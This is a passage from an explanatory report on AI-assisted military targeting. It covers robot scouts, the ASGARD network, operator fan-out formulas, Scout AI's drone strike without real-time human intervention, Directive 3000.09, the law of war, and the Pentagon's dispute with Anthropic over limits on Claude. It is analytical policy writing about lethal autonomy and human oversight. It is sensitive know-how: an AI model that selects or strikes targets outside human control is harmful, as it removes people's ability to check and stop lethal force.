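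The drills also did little to test the kill chain, although Kamara reports that the brigade's autonomous-vehicle training focused on speeding it up. First Lt. Ethan Burdette, who led the training, said it let the troops experiment with technology that reduces risk and extends their reach. An armed robot near the enemy can save the time an aircraft would need to arrive, but its operator still needs time to find the target on a screen and decide to shoot. The time from detection to firing hardly matters for clearing wire and laying mines, though both are useful jobs.

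CBS News reported that other armed machines at Cap Draa included explosive-carrying drones and a prototype quadcopter with a nine-millimeter rifle, but it did not explain how their operators chose or engaged targets.

### Scout robots in Kenya

The Gereon, a tracked electric vehicle, was more directly connected to the kill chain because its job in Kenya was to find targets. British troops there first tried it as a scout in 2025, during Exercise Haraka Storm. *UGVs put to the test*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, describes how an anti-tank platoon playing the enemy covered a Gereon with foliage and sent it up to 10 kilometers ahead. In one mission it located an armored vehicle and sent the data to a headquarters, enabling an HX-2 to hit the target.

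Capt. Nathan McCrae, the platoon commander, said the robot took about 40 minutes to get into a good position, much less time than a patrol would take. If he meant a full 10-kilometer trip, the robot averaged 15 kilometers an hour. A patrol walking at 4 kilometers an hour would need two and a half hours, so the robot would save nearly two hours. That would be a significant gain, though sensor-to-shooter time doesn't include it. McCrae also preferred to risk a robot rather than eight soldiers, and said the other side found the robot extremely hard to spot under its foliage.

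At Haraka Storm 2026 in Kenya, two Gereons sent their data directly into ASGARD. One of the Gereons also kept a continuous watch on an important supply route. The British government had presented the ASGARD network in July 2025, after a trial in Estonia. In *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, Rozouvan describes its sequence as sensing, identifying, choosing a weapon, deciding and striking. A drone, a radar or a soldier can supply the first report, and AI then helps identify and rank targets and suggests weapons.

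ARX Robotics announced in November 2026 that connecting ground robots to the British Army's Asgard target-detection network had made the whole cycle, from detecting to deciding to striking, ten times faster. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* puts the claim in its headline and names ARX as the source at the end. LB.ua's *ARX Robotics першою інтегрувала НРК у мережу виявлення цілей Asgard Британської армії* (2026), a Ukrainian report, attributes it to the company. The most careful account, the Polish site Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026), notes that ARX gave no method of measurement and no before-and-after times, and that nobody has explained which tasks the AI performed.

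Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if the new equipment sped up steps that took at least 90 percent of the original time. A scout robot doesn't choose weapons or approve strikes, so either those steps were already very quick or ASGARD sped them up too, in which case the network accounts for much of the gain.

The two-hour baseline probably predates ASGARD. Gen. Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, had already said of the network in 2025, "What took hours, now takes minutes", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. A tenfold cut, from two hours to 12 minutes, would fit his description even without a robot. To measure the Gereon's contribution, the brigade would have to compare ASGARD using the robot with ASGARD using an ordinary patrol that enters its own reports.

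The brigade is due to deploy to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027, so it has good reason to make that comparison soon. ARX and the army had shown in Estonia earlier in 2026 that a Gereon could work up to 20 kilometers ahead of the troops, LB.ua reports. At that distance the robot depends on its communications link. It uses the Starlink satellite network, although other connections are possible, according to Janes.

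### Army TIGER+ and the number of operators

South Korea has a different reason to want robots. Hwang (2026) explains in *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* that the country's falling birth rate is shrinking its pool of conscripts. A robot that needs a soldier to control it doesn't solve this problem, even if it keeps another soldier out of danger.

In October 2026, the South Korean army showed its plans in an exercise called Army TIGER+ at the Yangpyeong training ground, using 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types. After a drone found a simulated enemy position, an AI system recommended weapons, officers reviewed the recommendation, and a battalion commander made the final decision. A 120-millimeter mortar then fired, and three drones carrying grenades attacked a simulated group of enemy troops. Robots and drones also checked a minefield before soldiers and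 tanks entered it, and brought ammunition and first-aid kits to the troops at the end. The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* gives no times for these steps.

"If you want to operate 10 drones, you need 10 people," said Maj. Gen. Lee Kyung-jin, the army's policy chief, who wants one person to control several machines. One group of drones at the exercise already flew from a single ground station, but the newspaper doesn't report how many people worked there.

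Researchers call the number of robots one person can control the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. One is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far, and the other is how long a person then needs to put it right. In the form that later researchers use,

robots per operator = unattended time / attention time + 1

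If a robot can drive unattended for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one operator can control four robots, because nine minutes is enough time to give three others three minutes each. By the same formula, Lee's ten people for ten drones correspond to an unattended time of zero, which is realistic for a small attack drone whose pilot steers it by live video and can't look away.

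The formula assumes that the robots need help at different times. In combat they may all need it at once, for example when they come under fire together.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Longest wait if all need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent | None |
| 2 | 50 percent | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 75 percent | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 100 percent | 9 minutes |

If all four robots need help at once, the last one waits under fire for nine minutes before the operator gets to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct the formula by adding the waiting time to the attention time. The four robots wait 0, 3, 6 and 9 minutes, or 4.5 on average, so the corrected estimate is 9 / (3 + 4.5) + 1, or about 2.2 robots. That is the worst case, so the true figure for this operator would lie between two and four.

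Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defenses. Accounting for waiting lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators failed to notice that a drone needed attention, rather than because of queues. The prediction fell by 36 percent even with a highly automated system that left the operator to handle only exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance got much worse once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, three robots would already be too many in the example.

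Operators also don't leave robots alone for as long as they could. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood watched people direct simulated robots through a field of obstacles. The users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, and gave short, safe instructions because they didn't trust the robots. Better software helps only to the extent that people come to rely on it. Each extra robot also lengthens the attention time, since the operator has to decide which one to help next and remember what it was doing.

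*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied an exception to these small numbers: DARPA exercises in mock towns where one commander directed a mixed swarm of ground vehicles and drones. In the last exercise the swarm had more than 100 vehicles. The commander chose a "play" for a group, as a quarterback does, and made small adjustments rather than steering each vehicle, Adams told Oregon State University. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

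The basic formula doesn't cover this case, because it treats each robot as a separate job, while one play occupies dozens of robots at once. Plays are probably the best way to achieve what Lee wants, at least for moving and searching, but they help less with strikes. If ten drones each report a possible target and the operator has to check every one, the operator has ten separate jobs again, and they may well arrive at the same time.

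Gen. Kim Kyu-ha, the army's chief of staff, said that one-to-many control would need an integrated network as well as more drones. A network connects one operator to many machines, but it doesn't extend the time each machine can safely run unattended. The army began testing a squad of soldiers and robots in July 2026 and plans trials with a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028. Unlike a short demonstration, those trials could show how many operators the machines need over days of work.

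### Scout AI's strike on a truck

In February 2026, Scout AI demonstrated a system that does not need an operator for each machine. A commander typed in an objective, and a program called Fury Orchestrator turned it into a plan for one ground vehicle and several drones. An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters, or adjustable values, assigned the tasks, and smaller models on the vehicles turned them into driving and flying. The ground vehicle drove to its assigned point and released the drones. One of them found the target truck, and Fury redirected the others. A drone then flew into the truck and detonated its explosive charge "without real-time human intervention", Jacobs writes in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Afterwards, the software assessed the damage.

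According to Scout AI's own account, Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out, and a human operator remained "in the loop for supervision". The two accounts are compatible if the commander approved the plan at the start and nobody intervened afterwards. In that case, the commander approved an attack on a vehicle that fitted a description before any drone had found the truck, and the software selected the vehicle. In the South Korean drill, the commander gave the order after a drone had found the position. Neither account of the California strike specifies whether the supervisor could have called the drone back, or how many seconds were available to do so.

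Approving the plan first also shortens the measured time, just as commanders shorten it by setting their rules before a mission. Here, however, software also makes the identification that those rules depend on.

Scout AI says that it filmed real hardware without scripts or manual control. It doesn't say how many attempts it made, or whether other vehicles stood nearby that the drone could have hit by mistake. Finding one truck in an empty area would be easy, as it was for the software that looked for old tanks on a firing range. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who favors using AI in defense, told reporters that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

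## What human control of a strike means

Scout AI described its operator in California as "in the loop", although that person may have approved the attack before any drone had found the truck. An officer who studies a picture of a particular truck and orders a strike on it is also in the loop, but knows much more about the target than an operator who approves an attack before the truck is found.

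### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack unless a supervising person stops it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it, and the human may be on the loop or out of it.

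If the operator faints, a gun with a human in the loop won't fire, but a gun with a human on the loop will keep firing. Jamming has a similar effect on a weapon supervised by radio. Once the link fails, the weapon can keep firing with the human out of the loop, unless its designers have made it cease fire when it loses contact.

These terms describe who can start or stop an attack, but not what that person knows about the target, how long they have to decide, or how much one approval covers. A commander who signs a list of 40 targets without reading it is formally in the loop for all 40. A person can also be in the loop at one step of the kill chain but not at another, as when software identifies a launcher and an officer approves the strike based on that identification.

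### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy doesn't require a human in the loop. The 2023 revision kept the quoted wording from the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the new text, calls the phrase a centerpiece of the American position in UN discussions.

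Under this standard, people can exercise their judgment early. When a dozen missiles are seconds away from a ship, no sailor can approve each shot, so the crew exercises its judgment by deciding when to switch the defensive gun to automatic and where it may fire. For a strike on a house, the appropriate level of judgment is presumably much higher. That flexibility is useful, but the directive sets no minimum. Two generals could cite the same sentence, one to justify choosing only the area in which a drone searches and the other to insist on seeing every target. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up this ambiguity.

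Many campaigners prefer the standard of "meaningful human control", which the British advocacy group Article 36 brought into the international debate in 2013. The group wanted such control over each attack. That means someone with adequate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings makes a deliberate decision, and someone can still intervene in time.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control more exactly. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that ought to guide the people using it. A drone diving at a missile launcher would have to break off if a school bus stopped beside it, because a responsible commander would hold fire. Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using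 the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for it. On this account, a very capable weapon could be under meaningful control with nobody watching it, and a tired officer might lack meaningful control if he approves alerts he doesn't understand.

People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" therefore disagree about whether it rules out autonomous weapons altogether. They also haven't settled how much information is adequate, or how large an "individual attack" can be. In an emergency, the American standard of "appropriate" human involvement allows that involvement to shrink as far as the circumstances seem to require, while "meaningful" implies some minimum that applies however urgent the situation is.

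### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This class includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so it covers both human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

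The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. By that standard, an operator who fires a missile at a tank column crossing a bridge has selected the target, but if the operator sends the missile to look for any T-72, the missile selects the target.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the environment or the types of target requires a new review.

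Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or robots by attacking equipment rather than people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

In the first review, officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The weapon must finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. By the second review, the program must show that it has trained operators, completed a legal review and tested the weapon under realistic conditions. It must also have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

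The testing duties also cover semi-autonomous weapons. After the first operational test, the services must test later software changes to check that critical safety features still work, and watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests. If the Army built a recognition model like the 4th Infantry Division's into a weapon, it couldn't retrain the model in a week and send it to the front without these tests. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but it gives no permissible error rate.

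Military exercises fall largely outside the second review, because the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Formal development also begins fairly late, after a preliminary design review for most programs. A company could therefore bring an autonomous prototype to an exercise before senior officials had approved it at either stage, though troops and the public might reasonably assume they had.

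Outsiders can rarely find out whether a weapon has passed review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The directive excludes mines, such as the XM204 munitions that ULTRA laid in Morocco, and unarmed vehicles, such as the Gereon scout. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

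The directive requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's wider AI guidelines, but there is some evidence that its AI projects don't always follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts, so the problem is probably wider.

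### Changes in 2026

In The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on June 5, 2026 an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

Congress may define the American standard more closely. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review into law and spell out what appropriate human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, stop an attack and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic it uses to select targets. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would judge whether weapons worked as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the administration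 had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill in mid-November.

### Why targeting software may fall outside the rules

The directive doesn't apply to systems that are "not weapon systems". Maven helps staff choose targets, but a separate unit fires the weapon. If the Pentagon's lawyers treat Maven as command software, the directive doesn't cover it. If they treat it as part of the weapon it supports, the combination is semi-autonomous, because a person still selects the target. It would then need no senior review, but the directive's testing requirements would apply.

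The exemption makes sense if the person actually makes the choice. An analyst who has time to look only at the pictures the software highlights is choosing from a set it has already narrowed, and an officer who always accepts the top recommendation delays the strike without exercising judgment. An algorithm can therefore determine most of what a force attacks without the scrutiny it would get if it were installed in a drone.

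*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials focus too much on the drone and too little on the software commanding it. It proposes defining autonomous weapon systems to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also urges the United States to experiment with autonomous systems sooner.

This would cover software that sends drones to attack by itself, but not software that waits for a person to approve its recommendation. CSIS also suggests covering any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader and would probably include Maven. The Pentagon would have to choose between these versions. The broad one could overload senior officials with reviews of maps and messaging programs, so a sensible compromise might be to cover software that nominates or ranks targets.

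### Four strikes compared

The table applies the loop terms and the 2023 directive to four kinds of strike.

| Strike | Where the person stands | Likely class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander approves a target that software nominated | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, or not a weapon system | No |
| A gunner fires from a self-driving vehicle | In the loop for firing | Not autonomous | No, unless the gun also has an autonomous mode |
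| A drone hunts for a vehicle type in a set area and time | On the loop if someone can recall it, otherwise out | Autonomous | Yes |
| A system strikes after one opening command | In the loop for the plan, on or out of it for the target | Autonomous, unless the command named a particular target | Yes, if autonomous |

The commander in the first case can refuse the target, which is enough to count as a human in the loop and probably enough to meet the American standard. Whether the control is meaningful depends on what the screen shows. A commander who sees live video, the no-strike list and the reasons for the nomination can catch a mistake. If the screen shows only a label and coordinates, the commander still decides whether and when to strike but has to trust the identification.

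ULTRA, with its remotely fired gun, is an example of the second case. It has the clearest human control of the four, provided the camera gives a good view. Self-driving has little bearing on who selects the target. If the manufacturer added a mode in which the gun opened fire by itself, the whole system would need senior review, even if gunners never intended to use that mode, because the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode.

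In the third case, the commander chooses a type of vehicle, and the drone chooses the individual one. Because no one approves the individual target, the commander's control depends largely on limits on where and when the drone can attack. Suppose the area contains one launcher and 50 civilian trucks. The drone's software recognizes the launcher 90 percent of the time and mistakes a truck for one 2 percent of the time. If the drone comes across the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it takes for a launcher, it hits the launcher about 57 percent of the time and a civilian truck about 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it attacks nothing. If the area is smaller and contains the launcher and only five trucks, the chance of hitting a truck falls to about 5 percent.

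A commander who knows those numbers and picks the smaller area has exercised real judgment without seeing the target. But the estimate is only as accurate as the count of trucks, and traffic changes. A longer search gives more trucks time to enter the area.

Small differences in the commander's order can also change how the drone is classified. If the commander had seen a particular launcher and sent the drone to attack it, the drone would count as semi-autonomous. If the drone then attacked a different launcher, or a truck, that classification would describe what the commander intended better than what the drone did.

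The Scout AI demonstration resembles the fourth case. Its opening command leaves more to the software than the one in the drone hunt, since the software also decides which machines to send and what each should do. A commander who approves a detailed plan with a map, a weapon and a time limit may have as much control as in the third case. A commander who types "destroy the vehicles near the bridge" and accepts whatever plan comes back has less, because the harm to civilians depends on choices the commander hasn't considered.

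### What the law of war asks

The main treaty on how to conduct attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, South Korea and Morocco. The United States signed but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't bind American forces. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally required. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as customary duties, though it disputes some of the protocol's details.

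The rule of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, allows forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. When in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat that person as one under Article 50. The treaty doesn't define doubt as a percentage, so a commander can't satisfy this rule by setting the software's threshold at 0.8. Articles 51 and 57 contain the rule of proportionality, which commanders apply with the help of the collateral damage estimate.

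Precautions are the duties that bear most directly on the kill chain. Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack they expect to be disproportionate. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Where circumstances permit, they must warn civilians the attack may affect.

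These articles require people to make certain judgments, but they don't require a person to approve each shot. In the first two cases, it is fairly clear who makes those judgments and when. The commander who releases a drone to search for a vehicle type has to make them for everything the drone might attack before it returns. If there were 50 civilian trucks in the area and a 40 percent chance of hitting one, that commander would struggle to claim to have taken all feasible precautions if a smaller area or a live video link was available.

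The duty to cancel is harder to apply once nobody is watching. If a bus stops beside the launcher after the drone has lost its link, the danger may not become apparent to anyone. Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a good sensor might detect the bus sooner than a distant operator would. They can also point out that an artillery shell can't be recalled either, but a shell is in the air for only a minute or so, and its crew knows where it will land. A drone that searches for an hour leaves much more time for the commander's original judgment to become outdated.

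### Who answers for a wrong strike

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could kill people with no one we could fairly hold responsible. He considered whether responsibility could fall on the programmers, the commander or the machine. He thought a just war requires that someone can justly answer for each death, partly out of respect for the people killed.

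The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target. If the weapon learns and makes choices the programmers couldn't predict, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the weapon's use but didn't control the choice that killed someone, and blaming the commander seems less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. The machine can't take the blame either, because punishing it would mean nothing unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but can't bear full responsibility for what they do.

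One reply draws on command responsibility. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. Commanders can be liable if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that a subordinate was about to commit a violation, and they failed to do what they feasibly could to stop it. By analogy, a commander who knows that a drone mistakes one truck in 50 for a launcher, and sends it over a busy road anyway, is responsible for the result.

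The analogy is imperfect, since a drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would more naturally charge the commander for the decision to release it, and would usually have to prove intent or recklessness. If the drone fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to convict, as when a pilot makes a reasonable mistake. In both cases, the state can still owe compensation for violations by its forces.

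Sparrow, however, was concerned with fairness rather than the chance of a conviction. His argument is strongest against a machine whose choices nobody can anticipate, even in general terms, and weaker against a drone with measured error rates and a small search area, because the commander can understand the risk before accepting it. Testing therefore affects responsibility as well as safety. If the Pentagon sends a commander a drone without reliable error rates for snow or city traffic, much of the blame for an error in those conditions belongs to the officials who approved the drone. Dividing the blame fairly among them could still be difficult, especially if the reviews stay secret.

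### The Pentagon, the Red Cross and the UN talks

In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, promised to keep human judgment at the center of every targeting decision. Both statements appear in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The report covers a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without announcing it.

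The revised doctrine foresees a move from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. It says the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems, and it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The doctrine doesn't contradict the officials' assurance, because they were describing current practice and it describes a possible future. But the assurance covers only "critical" decisions, which it doesn't define, and it is a weaker commitment than a law or treaty.

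The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It would ban those that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a treaty would ban a drone that targets soldiers but might allow one that targets tanks in an empty desert. Vehicles with people inside would be among the difficult cases.

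States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva begin those negotiations.

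About 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that campaigners mostly blamed Russia for the obstruction.

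The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point. The parties have committed to developing an instrument, but the countries that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding treaty in 2028. States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without them, as others did over landmines in the 1990s, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to field these weapons.

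### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude model helps staff search Maven, also tried to set limits while negotiating a $200 million contract. It wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept limits from a contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. After the dispute became public in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that could expose military systems to sabotage.

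Anthropic argues that AI models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government argues that Anthropic's restrictions left it unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. Both arguments could be right, because a model can be too unreliable to select targets even if its supplier shouldn't be the one to decide that.

News reports don't give the contract's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the four cases suggest that much would depend on it. The contract would probably allow Claude to search records on behalf of an officer who then approves a strike. It is less clear whether it would allow Claude to write the plan for a system that strikes after one opening command and uses another company's software to select the target.

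The courts have considered the designation, but not whether Claude is safe to put in a weapon. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked it in March and ruled in August that it was "illegal and baseless". She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism. But the Pentagon had also made a second designation under a different rule, which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld two to one on September 25. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work, whatever the company's motives.

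The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The June presidential memorandum also gives the government more leverage over other suppliers. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and to use contracts to stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

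## Whether a person can check a target in the time that remains

Rules that call for human judgment depend on people having time to judge. At African Lion 2026, Gen. Anderson, the head of U.S. Africa Command, defended keeping a person in or on the loop. But he described thousands of targeting packages, generated and assessed in seconds, as more than people can handle alone, according to Small Wars Journal's *No One's Coming to Do it for Us* (2026). Finding out that a target is wrong usually takes longer than the second or two in which an officer can approve it.

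### What a real check needs

Requiring a person to approve a strike on the rocket launcher makes the strike safer only if that person could discover that the target is really a pipe truck, and then stop the strike. They need information from outside the software they are checking, enough time to use that information, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse without being penalized.

Suppose the screen shows a box labeled "launcher", a score of 0.9 and the video frame the software analyzed. The officer can catch a mistake that is visible in the frame, such as a truck carrying pipes that was labeled a launcher. To check anything the frame doesn't show, the officer needs another source, such as a second drone or a patrol that has been watching the road. A second screen doesn't count as another source if it draws on the same database.

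The time allowed for checking a target has to include asking a question and waiting for the answer. If a drone needs five minutes to fly around to the other side of a barn, a one-minute review can't use what it would see there. A skilled reviewer knows both the enemy's vehicles and the software's weaknesses. An officer who knows that an algorithm works badly in snow will check its alerts more carefully when there is snow on the ground.

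Authority is the hardest of these to observe from outside. An officer may be formally free to refuse a target and still expect trouble for doing so if a superior counts strikes. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that there is less room for deliberation once success is associated with the speed and scale of targeting. Gen. Kurilla judged Maven's development by the efficiency of targeting, which doesn't show that anyone suffered for refusing a target. But if a measure of efficiency counts only strikes, every refusal looks like wasted work. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is better in this respect, because dismissing a target also counts as a decision.

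### Seconds per decision

At 1,000 decisions an hour, one approver has 3.6 seconds for each. If the roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell split the decisions evenly, each person has about 72 seconds per decision, but they also have to choose weapons and coordinate with other units in that time. At the 1,500 targets a day discussed at Dynamic Front, one approver working around the clock has about 58 seconds per target. Both rates are goals that no exercise is known to have reached.

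The 58-second figure also depends on someone else having already removed the false alerts. Software with 31 percent precision would produce 4,800 alerts, and an approver who had to sort through them all would have only 18 seconds for each.

Working in shifts doesn't change this, because three approvers who each work eight hours still have 58 seconds per target. The time increases only if several people review targets at once. In the invented targeting cell, a commander and a lawyer spent 10 minutes on each launcher. At that pace, 1,500 targets a day would require just over 10 pairs on duty at all times, or about 31 pairs over three shifts. A large army could probably find them if it wanted to. Making 1,000 decisions an hour would require 167 pairs on duty at once, which is much less realistic.

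Commanders can also group targets. An officer who approves six launchers in one field as a single decision has 21.6 seconds instead of 3.6, but has to be sure that all six are launchers. Delegation helps more. If 50 firing units each made 20 of the 1,000 decisions, an approver in each unit would have three minutes per decision. The Army would then need 50 people with the training and information to make those decisions, and probably couldn't assign each of them a lawyer.

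All these figures are averages, but launchers tend to appear together, for example when the enemy begins a barrage. An approver may therefore have nothing to do for an hour and then receive 40 targets in five minutes.

Software could also give reviewers more time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which people leave technical details to the system and spend more time on choices such as how to comply with the law of war. In the hypothetical two-hour kill chain, passing data faster saved 57 minutes. The staff could spend 10 of those minutes on a second look and still strike 47 minutes sooner. But if the commander uses all the saved time to attack more targets, there is none left for a second look.

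### How many false targets get through

The software that searched 10,000 objects produced 90 true alerts and 198 false ones. The table shows what three imaginary reviewers, with invented rates, would do with them. The second and third both keep 95 percent of the true alerts, but one rejects half of the false alerts and the other rejects 90 percent.

| Reviewer | True targets approved | False targets approved | Share of approvals that are false | Alerts refused |
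|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 198 | 69 percent | 0 |
| Rejects half of the false alerts | About 86 | 99 | 54 percent | About 104 |
| Rejects 90 percent of the false alerts | About 86 | About 20 | 19 percent | About 183 |

More than half of the second reviewer's approvals are wrong, even though that reviewer rejects more than a third of the alerts and could sincerely claim to be checking them. The third reviewer does far better but still approves about 20 false targets.

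Even a careful reviewer can approve more false targets than real ones when real targets are scarce. If the area contained only 10 military vehicles, the software would produce 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones. The third reviewer would approve 8 or 9 real vehicles and 20 other objects, so about 70 percent of the approvals would be false.

How quickly these rates get worse under time pressure depends on what the system has mistaken for a target. A person can dismiss a shadow or a shed in a second but might need several minutes to rule out a pipe truck or a good decoy, so those are the false alerts a hurried reviewer is most likely to accept.

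### Experiments with people and machine advice

A reviewer who has enough time to check a target may still accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

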